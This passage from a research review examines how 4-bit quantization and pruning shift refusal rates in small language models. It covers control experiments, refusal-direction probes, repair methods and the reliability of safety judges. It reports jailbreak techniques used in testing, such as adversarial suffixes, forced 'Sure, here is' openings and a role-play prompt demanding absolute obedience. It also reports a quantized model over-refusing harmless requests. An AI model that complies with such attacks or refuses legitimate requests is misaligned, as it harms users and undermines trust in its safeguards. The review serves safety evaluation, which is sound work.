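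The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% for the original. This comparison was not part of the registered plan and rests on a net change of 12 requests out of 210. Refusals of the plainly worded harmless prompts in XSTest stayed at about 17%. The 4-bit model seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in a jailbreak style, rather than better at recognizing harm. This would turn away some legitimate users along with the attackers.

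Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting, with changes of −1.6 points in the forced start and +3.8 in the free start. Two secondary tests suggest that the model may still have become slightly more compliant. The 4-bit copy's rate of fulfilling harmful requests in SORRY-Bench was 3.8 points higher, and its rate of refusing harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks was 8.6 points lower.

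### Errors of the same size in other patterns

To find out what sets the direction of the two shifts, Kaya subtracted the original weights from the rounded ones, which gives the error on every weight. Adding altered versions of this error to the 16-bit model produced the controls:

- The mirrored error has the opposite sign on every weight, so a weight that rounding raised by 0.01 goes down by 0.01.
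- The shuffled errors are the same numbers, moved at random among the 64 weights of each group.
- The Gaussian errors are random draws from a bell curve, scaled so that each row of a matrix receives as much error in total as it did from rounding.

As a check, adding the unaltered rounding error back reproduced both shifts, +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows each version's change in the rate of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

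| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The random errors raised refusals in some versions of each model and lowered them in others, and the average changes are close to zero. Neither mirrored result is significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the result of real rounding. If refusals depended only on the size of the error, the mirrored and random errors should have shifted each model the way rounding did.

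The first-order approximation that Razan and Shivam used for single decisions predicts this outcome for the whole rate. Under this approximation, reversing every error reverses the shift, and random errors give shifts that average zero over many draws. The approximation isn't exact, and in Llama about 3.3 points of the shift did not change sign with the error.

Kaya calls both shifts "rounding-specific", but the controls don't show that rounding is a more dangerous kind of error than random noise. One Gaussian version raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, and one shuffled version lowered it by 7.3. The six random results for Llama have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The shift from real rounding is less than two standard deviations from their average, so it could be a fairly extreme draw from the same distribution. The study's confidence intervals account for uncertainty from the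 choice of prompts but not from the small number of random draws.

Llama may also tend to shift in the same direction under random error. Its shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while its Gaussian versions averaged +2.5. Shuffling keeps the sum of the errors within each group and Gaussian noise does not, so shuffling may preserve part of the real pattern. Three versions of each kind are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

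How strongly a model reacts seems to depend on the model and the setting. Kaya tried four controls on Qwen3-4B in the forced start, where it had shown no shift, and none changed its rate by more than 1.1 points.

### Half the error, and almost no loss of likelihood

Kaya also multiplied the real rounding error by one half and by two. The study measured general damage as the increase in loss per token on the original model's own replies to 200 harmless prompts.

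| Size of the error | Qwen2.5-3B: added loss | Qwen2.5-3B: shift in harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B: added loss | Llama-3.2-3B: shift in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Real | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Double | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |

Halving the error in Llama removed almost seven-eighths of the added loss but less than half of the shift in compliance. The remaining added loss was probably too small for a perplexity check to detect. A compression method that introduces less error could therefore pass a perplexity check more easily and still change what the model refuses.

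Loss and refusal rate probably scale differently with the error because the original model wrote the replies used to measure loss. Almost any change to its weights makes those replies less probable, and the mirrored error also raised Llama's loss, by 0.061. The original model's loss is therefore near its minimum, where the increase in loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error and so shrinks faster than the error does. Its refusal rate is not at a minimum or maximum, so it can move either way, and in these tests it moved roughly in proportion to the error.

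The drop in likelihood also did not predict which models and formats would shift most. Of the three models, Llama lost the least likelihood at 4 bits but had the largest shift. Qwen2.5-3B lost more likelihood with MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, than with the default method (0.265 against 0.144), yet MXFP4 hardly changed its forced-start rate.

Kaya measured likelihood instead of running MMLU as planned, so the study has no task benchmark. It is good evidence that perplexity can miss a shift in refusals, but it doesn't show whether MMLU or LongBench would miss the same shift. The half-size copy is also an experimental model with 16-bit weights, which no ordinary quantizer would produce.

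### Other 4-bit formats and the refusal direction

Quantizers that people actually use leave errors with different patterns, and they shifted the two models differently.

| 4-bit format | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm default | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | Copy failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly. Q4_K_M uses 5.0 bits per weight, slightly more than the default, but that doesn't explain the difference in Qwen, because another mlx-lm copy of Qwen with the same number of bits per weight still gave 4.1 points more harmful replies.

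The overall similarity between two formats' error patterns is a poor predictor of whether they will shift a model's behaviour in the same way. In Llama, the errors of MXFP4 were almost unrelated to those of the default method (a cosine similarity of 0.07, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated), yet both formats made the model comply less. This again hints that Llama tends to refuse somewhat more when it is disturbed, although AWQ and Q4_K_M did not have that effect.

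The refusal direction looked like a better candidate, because removing it makes models stop refusing. Kaya measured how far each copy's activations extended along this direction just before the model wrote its first free token. Real rounding lowered this value by 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start, towards compliance, and raised it by 0.13 in Llama with a free start, towards refusal. The mirrored errors moved both values the other way.

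These shifts fit the behaviour, but similar shifts also occurred where behaviour did not change. In Qwen's free start, rounding lowered the value by 1.42, more than in the forced start, but the model did not comply significantly more often. MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61 in the forced start without changing behaviour. In Llama, the doubled error caused the largest drop in compliance but moved the value the opposite way from what that drop would predict. Across all the copies, the link between the value and compliance was weak in Llama (a rank correlation of −0.54, p = 0.047) and not significant in Qwen (−0.44, p = 0.10). Checking this one direction therefore cannot replace testing the replies.

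### Random error and general ability

Earlier research compared how rounding and random error affect general ability. In *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) added artificial errors, matched in size to those of 8-bit rounding, to the weights and activations of four models. They then tested whether the models could predict the last word of a passage. The artificial errors did about as much harm as rounding in two BLOOM models, but much more harm than rounding in two early LLaMA models.

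Gong and colleagues got similar results whether the random errors followed a bell curve, followed a flat distribution, or had a constant size with random signs. Where the errors fell mattered more. The models did best when large values got large errors and small values got small ones, and they lost almost all their performance when this was reversed. So two errors of equal total size can do very different amounts of damage to ordinary ability as well.

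Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, ran a similar comparison on 8,398 multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-0.6B. The 16-bit model answered 49.6% correctly. Simple 4-bit rounding lowered this to 36.8%, and three versions of matched Gaussian noise lowered it to 38.4% on average. Rounding changed 50.6% of the answers, while the five noise versions they tried changed between 45% and 68%. For this very small model, the effects of rounding looked like those of another random sample of noise.

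A large random error nearly always lowers accuracy, because it destroys knowledge the model learned in training. An error can either raise or lower the refusal rate, however, because that rate only reflects where the model draws the line between requests it answers and requests it refuses. Averaging over many random errors would therefore show the loss of accuracy but could hide the shifts in refusal, since increases and decreases can cancel out.

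### Random error and harmful replies

Two other studies found that noise weakened safety in nearly every test, which seems to contradict Kaya's results, which went in both directions. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations at every layer while the models answered harmful requests. At the strongest noise setting, the share of unsafe replies rose from 1% to 31% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Gemma-2B.

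For each model, they searched for noise levels that changed the score significantly while the text stayed readable, rather than matching the noise to the error of any quantizer. The size of the effect is therefore partly a result of the search. Five of the seven models they report in detail also began with unsafe replies to at most 6% of requests, so random changes could hardly do anything except add harmful replies. In Kaya's two main cases, the original rates were 18% and 45%, which left room for the rate to fall as well. Yi-1.5-6B supports this reading. Its rate of unsafe replies began at 30% in the noise experiment, fell to 27.5% at the weakest noise, and rose to about 35% at the strongest levels.

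Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. Shahani and Scheutz found no noise level at which it gave readable harmful answers, because it went straight from coherent refusals to gibberish or silence. They suggest that its reinforcement learning embedded refusal more deeply. But when Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the KV caches of eleven models, Qwen2.5-7B was by far the most fragile. Resistance to one kind of error therefore does not guarantee resistance to another, although gibberish makes both results harder to interpret.

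The other study, *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared 4-bit weights with random weight noise in Llama-3-8B. Rounding raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0 and the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful reply from 10.7% to 21.0%. Medium noise raised perplexity much more, to 13.9, but raised the share of harmful replies only to 15.7%. Two other ways of counting harmful replies gave the same order. Perplexity would therefore have wrongly ranked the rounded copy as safer than the noisy one. However, the study did not match the errors in size, so it cannot separate the effect of an error's pattern from the effect of its size.

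The closest parallel to Kaya's controls is a test of a harmless preference. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a copy that had been told to love pandas. The trained model named the panda as its favourite animal with a probability of 53–56%, though its training data never mentioned pandas. One 4-bit method raised this to 61–67%, and another, NF4, lowered it to 28–30%. The two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%.

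Shuffling the first method's errors within groups of 64 weights alone produced both outcomes. Measured against models trained on neutral numbers, the hidden preference ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original strength. When Masud and Shefa trained the model on text that openly praised pandas, the same treatments left the preference at 0.64 to 1.19 times its original strength. Developers train refusals on explicit examples, so refusals may behave more like this steadier preference. The hidden preference also involved larger changes to the weights, which could explain why it varied more.

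### Why audits can disagree

Even when Kaya's controls hold the size of the error fixed, the direction of the shift varies. Two audits of the same model at 4 bits can therefore reach different conclusions even if both are done correctly. An auditor who tested Llama-3.2-3B in the mlx-lm format would report fewer successful jailbreaks, while one who tested the Q4_K_M file would report no clear change.

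The choice of prompts can also change the result for a single file. Qwen2.5-3B's default 4-bit copy looks less safe in the forced-start test and unchanged in the free-start test. When Kaya gave Llama the same 400 jailbreak prompts but began its reply with "Sure, here is", its 10-point drop shrank to 1.3 points. Llama's extra caution apparently affects how it begins its reply, so a test that supplies the beginning will not detect it.

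This explanation covers shifts of the size Kaya measured, in models of three to four billion weights. It doesn't readily account for the losses of more than 50 points that Kadadekar found in some AWQ and GPTQ copies, since even the doubled rounding error moved Llama by only 17.8 points. A faulty file or a change of software is still a more likely cause of losses that large.

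## What internal measurements and repairs show about the cause

A compressed model's replies can show that it refuses differently, but not what changed inside it. To find the cause, researchers have measured models internally before and after compression, and repaired compressed copies to see what restores the refusals. Most of these measurements indicate that the refusal mechanism survives quantization. The repairs can change safety a great deal while barely changing capability scores, but they do not establish which weights caused the loss of safety.

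### Four probes on the AWQ and GPTQ copies

To find out why so many of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies had lost refusals, Kadadekar ran four internal probes on them and on their 16-bit originals. Each probe compared a copy with its original on one quantity:

- how uncertain the model is about the first token of its reply
- which way the refusal direction points
- how confident the model is in its predictions generally
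- how much error quantization adds to "safety-associated" neurons, the 5% in each examined layer whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless prompts

The refusal direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 in every quantized copy, including the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points. The safety-associated neurons had 1.39 times as much error as the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But this ratio was no higher in the copies with hidden failures than in the rest, and the other three probes did not separate the two groups either.

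This null result is weaker than it sounds. Two of the probes have a p-value of 0.606, which an exact rank test of seven copies against four can produce (200 of 330 possible arrangements). Kadadekar therefore seems to have compared the seven hidden failures with the other four quantized copies. Two of those four, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, had lost refusals as well as quality, so even a probe that tracked lost refusals perfectly would have had trouble separating the groups.

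The probes could also have missed any part of the losses that came from the change of software and not from the weights.

The error ratio of 1.39 may have an explanation unrelated to safety. Picking neurons by the absolute difference in their activations favours those with large activations, and large values usually come with large errors. Comparing them with equally active neurons that do not respond to harm would show whether the ratio is related to safety. Kadadekar presents the ratio as descriptive, not causal.

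The wording of the refusals was a better guide than any internal probe. Copies that lost more refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways (a correlation of −0.78 with the change in refusal rate) and wrote longer ones (−0.66). In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 34 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. An index built from four such features flagged all ten hidden failures and near cases and cleared 23 of the 45 modified copies. However, Kadadekar chose the features and the cut-off on these same copies. The index also requires replies to harmful requests, so it saves little compared with testing safety directly.

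### Refusal directions after pruning

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared refusal directions in pruned and quantized copies of Llama-2-7B Chat and Llama-3-8B. They found that a single direction still controlled refusal after compression. For each copy, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to calculate a candidate direction at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the one that best controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the compressed models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

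In the quantized copies, the best direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original model, and its cosine similarity to the original model's direction was 0.99 or higher. The pruned copies varied much more. The attack success rates below come from 100 AdvBench requests, given plainly or with a GCG-style adversarial suffix.

| Model | Half the weights removed by | Cosine with original direction | Attack success, plain (%) | Attack success, suffix (%) |
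|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None (original) | – | 16 | 9 |
| | Smallest weights | 0.34 | 60 | 35 |
| | Wanda, safety sample | 0.35 | 17 | 13 |
| | Wanda, general sample | 0.54 | 17 | 24 |
| Llama-3-8B | None (original) | – | 1 | 1 |
| | Wanda, safety sample | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |
| | Wanda, general sample | 0.90 | 4 | 13 |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shifted direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. Their table gives only limited support for this. Two of the Llama-2 copies have almost the same cosine, yet one complied with 60% of plain requests and the other with 17%. In Llama-3, the copy whose direction moved less was easier to attack with suffixes.

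The low cosines are also hard to interpret because in most pruned copies the best direction came from a different layer or token position, and directions from different places can differ even within one unmodified model. The only pruned copy whose direction came from the original layer and position has the highest cosine in the table. The comparison with quantization is uneven. Chhabra and Khalili give a compression rate of 50% for every method, but for a 16-bit model that means rounding weights to 8 bits, a much milder change than deleting half of them. They report no attack success rates for the quantized copies.

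The two Wanda calibration samples give better evidence about cause, because Wanda removed the same number of weights with each. The safety sample consisted of harmful requests with refusals, and the general sample had no safety-related prompts. Suffix attacks succeeded on 13% of requests with the safety sample and 24% with the general sample in Llama-2, and on 4% and 13% in Llama-3. Average accuracy on five capability tests was lower with the safety sample, by 1.7 points in Llama-2 and 0.3 points in Llama-3. The calibration text can therefore affect how much refusal survives, with little loss of capability. However, the safety sample and the test requests both came from AdvBench.

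### How a direction can survive while behaviour changes

Because the refusal direction is a difference between two averages, it can stay fixed while both averages move. Suppose rounding adds the same vector *c* to every activation. The subtraction removes it:

(μ_harmful + *c*) − (μ_harmless + *c*) = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Rounding can shift every request along the refusal direction while leaving the direction itself unchanged, so that the cosine between the old and new directions is 1. Suppose harmful requests average 10 along the direction, harmless ones average 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. If rounding lowers every value by 1, the averages become 9 and 1, and their difference is still 8. But a borderline harmful request falls from 6.5 to 5.5, and the model answers it. Kaya found shifts of this kind along the refusal direction, though they did not reliably match the changes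 in behaviour.

Cosine similarity also ignores length, so if compression halved the gap between harmful and harmless requests without changing its direction, the gap's cosine similarity to the original would still be 1. Averaging hides errors that differ from prompt to prompt. Over 128 prompts, it shrinks unrelated errors by a factor of about 11, so the average can stay close to the original even when individual requests cross the boundary in both directions.

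A cosine of 0.97 between the old and new directions still means an angle of about 14 degrees, so the part of the new direction perpendicular to the old one is 24% as long as the whole. Rounding also changes the weights of the later layers that have to turn the signal into a refusal, so the network may respond differently even when the direction at one layer is intact.

### Recognizing danger before the reply

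A model could fail to refuse because it no longer recognizes a request as harmful, or because it recognizes the harm and answers anyway. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tried to measure recognition separately from refusal. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce later. They took the 100 highest-ranked tokens at each layer just before the reply began, and counted how many were on a fixed list of 170 words about danger, illegality and refusal.

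Prosvirnin and colleagues' main score is the probability that a random harmful prompt produces more of these words than a random harmless one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The 313 harmful prompts came from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and the 320 harmless prompts sound alarming. They then had the models reply, and a trained grader scored how harmful the replies were. They compared 16-bit models with 8-bit and 4-bit NF4 copies. The 4-bit separations below are calculated from the reported changes.

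| Model | Separation, 16-bit | Separation, 4-bit | Harmful replies, 16-bit (%) | Harmful replies, 4-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4 | 87.5 |

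Four-bit rounding clearly weakened recognition in only one ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B. No model, including that one, gave more harmful replies, and refusals of the harmless prompts changed by at most one percentage point. An internal measure can therefore get worse while behaviour stays the same, the reverse of what Kadadekar found.

The study also counted words that signal willingness to comply. In the three ordinary Qwen3 models, 4-bit rounding made these words more typical of harmful prompts, and Prosvirnin and colleagues call this the main vulnerability of quantized models. Their behavioural results do not support that claim, at least for plain requests. The researchers also caution that a polite refusal contains some of the same words, so rounding may have changed only the style of refusing. Jailbreaks might reveal a smaller safety margin, but the study did not use any.

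A deliberate edit to the weights had removed the refusal direction from the last model in the table. Rounding improved the model's recognition, and Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly undid the edit. The model's replies hardly changed, however. It gave about nine fewer harmful replies out of 313, and its refusal rate, measured by counting stock phrases, stayed at zero.

### Rounding or retraining?

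Some quantization methods also train the model, and training alone can weaken refusals. *Q-resafe* (2025) applied three such methods to Llama-2-7B Chat, and its results can be used to estimate how much of the damage comes from rounding and how much from training. AQLM fine-tunes the model after rounding, LLM-QAT trains all the weights while simulating low precision, and QLoRA trains a small set of extra weights on top of a rounded model.

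Each method used one of three training sets: ordinary conversations, ten examples that teach absolute obedience, or ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The original model complied with 0.3% of AdvBench requests. The table shows the compliance rates after training and those of a 16-bit model trained on the same examples. After obedience training, the test prompt also told the model to obey the user absolutely, which may account for part of the compliance in those tests.

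| Version | Ordinary conversations (%) | Obedience examples (%) | Harmful examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, trained | Not reported | 68.2 | 50.0 |
| 4-bit AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| 4-bit LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| 4-bit QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

Most of the damage in the obedience tests also occurred without quantization, as did well over half of the damage with the harmful examples. With 100 harmful examples instead of ten, the 16-bit model complied with 80.3% of requests and the AQLM copy with 81.9%.

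The 16-bit comparison is missing for ordinary conversations, the case that matters most to a well-meaning developer, but the 8-bit results give a hint about the cause. Rounding errors are small at 8 bits, yet the three methods still gave rates of 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%, within two points of the 4-bit results. If rounding had caused most of the loss, the 8-bit copies should have been much safer than the 4-bit ones, so training is the more likely cause down to 4 bits. Below that, precision mattered more, and QLoRA's rate reached 67.3% at 3 bits and 82.0% at 2 bits.

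The quality scores would have given little warning of the safety change. On MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, the LLM-QAT copy trained on ordinary conversations scored 6.71, slightly above the original's 6.65. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, the copy scored 66.5%, down from the original's 71.4%.

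The study reports that the model compressed to 4 bits with AWQ, which involves no training, complied with 42.4% of requests under an attack that varies the sampling settings. The 16-bit model complied with 25.1% under the same attack and setting, so that is the right baseline, rather than the 0.3% for plain requests.

### Repairing the quantized copy

The repair in *Q-resafe* trains the quantized copy to prefer the original model's behaviour:

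1. Both models reply to the same prompts. The original's reply counts as preferred and the copy's as rejected.
2. Each weight *w* receives an importance score, |*w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*|, averaged over the prompts. *L* is the negative log-probability of a reply, so the score estimates how strongly the weight affects it.
3. Training raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, but changes only the highest-scoring weights. The software recalculates the scores from time to time and rounds the changes to low precision.

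The repair, using ordinary conversations as training data, lowered the attack success rate on 4-bit Llama-2 to 1.8%. Copies trained on 100 harmful examples complied with 14.1% of requests after the repair, compared with 81.9% to 95.7% under the methods without it.

The study calls the weights it changes a small, safety-critical portion, but by default it changes 60% of the weights. Varying that percentage shows how much the choice of weights matters.

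| Share of weights open to change | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 7.3 |

Safety improved steadily as more weights could change, with no sign that the damage was confined to a small group of them. Ordinary preference training without selection did equally well (both methods reached 2.4% on a QLoRA copy) but took about three times as long. The study does not compare the selected weights with an equal number of random ones. The MT-Bench score rose along with safety and ended above the original model's. This repair therefore improved the model generally, and is poor evidence that safety can recover separately from general ability.

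A version of the repair for AWQ is closer to a causal test because it requires no training. It keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds only the rest. The attack success rates below are averages over six sampling settings.

| Llama-2-7B Chat | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 24.6 | 6.65 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 36.4 | 6.51 |
| 4-bit, selected weights kept at 16 | 25.0 | 6.52 |
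| 8-bit AWQ | 34.6 | 6.58 |
| 8-bit, selected weights kept at 16 | 22.5 | 6.61 |

Here safety returned to the original level while the quality score did not change. But this result does not show where the damage was. If the default share applies, the repaired copy kept 60% of its weights unrounded and averaged about 11 bits per weight. Restoring that much of a model would probably undo most kinds of damage.

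The 8-bit copy's rounding steps are about one-seventeenth the size of the 4-bit copy's, yet its attack success rate was only 1.8 points lower. Part of the increase may therefore come from something both AWQ copies share, such as the software that ran them, rather than from rounding.

Chhabra and Khalili tried a much smaller intervention on their pruned models. They changed the weights of a single layer to strengthen its output along the original refusal direction:

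*W*_new = *W* + α · *r* *r*ᵀ *W*

Here *r* is the original direction and α is 0.01 or 0.02. In the Llama-2 copy pruned by Wanda with the general sample, the success rate of suffix attacks fell from 24% to about 14%, a relative drop of 41% that recovered about two-thirds of the safety loss. Average accuracy went from 61.2% to 61.1%. In the copy without its smallest weights, the success rate of plain attacks fell only from 60% to about 48%, so most of the loss remained. Some of the other reported gains are tiny in absolute terms. An 18% reduction in one Llama-3 copy started from a rate of 1%, so it amounts to less than one reply in 100.

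### Quantizing with safety as a goal

Quantizers usually choose their settings to reproduce the original model's outputs as closely as possible. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed that goal. Their method rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits. Before rounding, it multiplies the weights by a matrix and the activations by its inverse, which leaves the unrounded output unchanged but can make the numbers easier to round. The method learns these matrices by minimizing

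loss = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − α · KL(base ‖ quantized)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term pulls the quantized copy towards the safety-trained chat model, using the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second term pushes it away from the base model, which has had no safety training, using the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. The calibration data are 128 passages from Wikipedia and contain no harmful requests.

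On Llama-3.1-8B, Wee and colleagues kept the rest of the procedure fixed and varied only the loss.

| Version | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit chat model | 7.23 | 68.25 | 62.6 |
| 4-bit, squared error | 8.37 | 62.21 | 57.2 |
| 4-bit, first term only | 8.29 | 62.78 | 57.5 |
| 4-bit, both terms | 8.41 | 62.73 | 60.1 |

Adding the second term raised the safety score by 2.6 points and left MMLU almost unchanged. A choice made during quantization can therefore give two copies of a model different safety scores even when their MMLU scores are nearly the same. The safety gains were smaller on other models, 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B, and Llama-2-7B's average on 11 capability tests was 1.1 points lower.

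However, SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, and Kharinaev and colleagues found that a model kept its score after its refusal direction was removed. Wee and colleagues also plot AdvBench attack success for Qwen2-7B, where their copy did best, but there is little evidence on actual refusals. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The safety score was 58.1 with a weight α of 0.5, lower than with 0.1 or 0.2, and Wee and colleagues chose 0.75 after seeing results on the same benchmark.

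Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, went further and used quantization to restore refusals that fine-tuning had damaged. They first trained a simple linear classifier at each layer of the original model to tell harmful from harmless requests by their activations. They then quantized the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, adjusting the scaling and clipping of its numbers towards two goals. For harmless inputs, the quantized layer had to reproduce the fine-tuned layer's output. For harmful inputs, it had to minimize

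log(1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

where *h* is the quantized activation and *w* and *b* define the classifier's boundary. This quantity shrinks as the activation moves deeper into the harmful side.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B Chat on general instructions mixed with different shares of malicious examples. With 20% malicious examples, the model gave harmful replies to 51.0% of AdvBench requests. The repair reduced this to 11.0%, while the MMLU score fell from 47.9% to 47.3%. Averaged over five mixtures, harmful replies fell from 37.3% to 7.6% and MMLU from 47.9% to 47.2%. The main comparison does not include an ordinary 8-bit version, so it does not show how plain rounding would have affected the fine-tuned model.

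Harmful replies changed by 40 points while the MMLU score changed by 0.6 points, which is strong evidence that safety and the kind of capability MMLU measures can change separately. But the same experiment shows that a successful repair does not reveal the cause, because fine-tuning did the damage and adjusting quantization settings repaired it. Similarly, a repair that restores refusals after quantization may compensate for the damage elsewhere in the network.

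To locate the damage, an experimenter would have to restore a chosen set of weights, show that restoring an equal number of random weights helps less, and show that rounding only the chosen set brings the damage back. The KV cache repairs included part of this test, since protecting Qwen's first two layers worked and protecting two other layers did not. For weights, Prosvirnin and colleagues mention, without figures, that restoring a few layers of a 4-bit model to 16 bits noticeably changed its behaviour. They chose those layers by the refusal direction, not by where the danger words were most distinctive.

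### Unfamiliar attacks and harmless requests

Nearly all the evidence that these repairs restore refusal comes from AdvBench. Chhabra and Khalili used AdvBench prompts both to define their refusal direction and to test the repair. Their tests included a few suffixes prepared in advance, but no search for new suffixes against the repaired model. *Q-resafe* adds attacks that vary the sampling settings, and its repair held up against them. The study also tested copies trained on obedience examples with a role-play prompt, which tells the model that it is no longer an AI and must obey absolutely. At 4 bits, the repaired Llama-2 copy complied with 13.6% of those requests, compared with 75.5% to 83.4% for the unrepaired copies. But the obedience examples were built around the same kind of prompt, so this did not test the repair against an unfamiliar attack. The main results for *Q-realign* use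 only AdvBench requests. A repaired copy may therefore refuse blunt requests again and still be easier to jailbreak than the original.

The main results for the four repairs don't include over-refusal rates. This matters most for the methods that push activations towards refusal or towards the harmful side of a boundary, because adding the refusal direction also makes a model refuse harmless requests. MT-Bench scores would reveal a model that refused everyday questions, but probably not one that refused only harmless questions that sound alarming.

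## How reliable the safety measurements are, and what an adequate check requires

Nearly every result on compressed models depends on a person or program labelling each reply as a refusal or not. If the labels are wrong, or would differ on a second run, a reported loss of refusals may be a measurement artefact. This problem invalidates some findings, but not all of them.

### Keyword counts and judges

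Keyword searches and judges can disagree widely about how often a model refuses. For the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar found a 65.45 percentage point gap between the refusal rate based on keywords and the one based on a judge's labels. Yet by the judge's labels, no Q4_K_M copy's refusal rate differed from its original's by more than 2.73 points. An error that affects the original and the copy equally cancels when an evaluator subtracts one model's rate from the other's.

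Errors that change with compression do not cancel when a compressed copy is compared with the original. Keyword counts are prone to such errors because a compressed copy may refuse in phrases that are not on the keyword list. The largest loss among the GPTQ copies was 68.18 points by Kadadekar's direct count, which appears to rely on keywords, but no GPTQ copy changed by more than 51.36 points by the judge's labels.

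Judges have the same problem in a milder form. Let *p* be the true share of harmful replies, *s* the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as harmful. Then

measured rate = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

If *s* and *f* are the same for both models, the measured change is the true change multiplied by *s* − *f*, so it is too small but never appears when there is no true change. If *f* differs, the measured rate can change even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose 10% of both models' replies are harmful, *s* is the same for both, and *f* is 2% for the original and 12% for a copy that rambles. The measured rate is then 9 points higher for the copy.

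In Kaya's forced-start test of Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies from the original and the 4-bit copy combined as harmful, but 38.3% were harmful according to the human labels. The human labels agreed with 86% to 92% of the judge's harmful labels. These figures imply that the judge caught about 49% of harmful replies (*s* ≈ 0.49) and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless ones (*f* ≈ 0.04). At those rates, the judge's rise of 6.2 points would correspond to a true rise of about 14. The human labels showed a rise of 19.4 points, with a wide interval. Ordinary judge error could therefore explain much of the difference between the two estimates without casting doubt on the direction of the shift.

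The judge and the human labels agreed on 78% of replies for Qwen2.5-3B, 81% for Llama-3.2-3B and 90% for Qwen3-4B. Agreement was high for Qwen3-4B partly because few of its replies were harmful. Two labellers assigning labels at random, in the same proportions, would agree on about 79% of its replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. It was 0.50 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.60 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.52 for Qwen3-4B.

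In Qwen2.5-3B, 85% of the 4-bit copy's replies reached the 128-token limit. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 27.9% of truncated replies and 12.9% of complete ones. But truncation did not create the shifts. When the limit was tripled on a subset of 150 prompts, Qwen's shift grew from 4.0 to 6.0 points and Llama's free-start drop stayed at 10.7 points. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, also measured a rise for Qwen (11.0 points) and a drop for Llama (7.2 points).

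### When two judges agree

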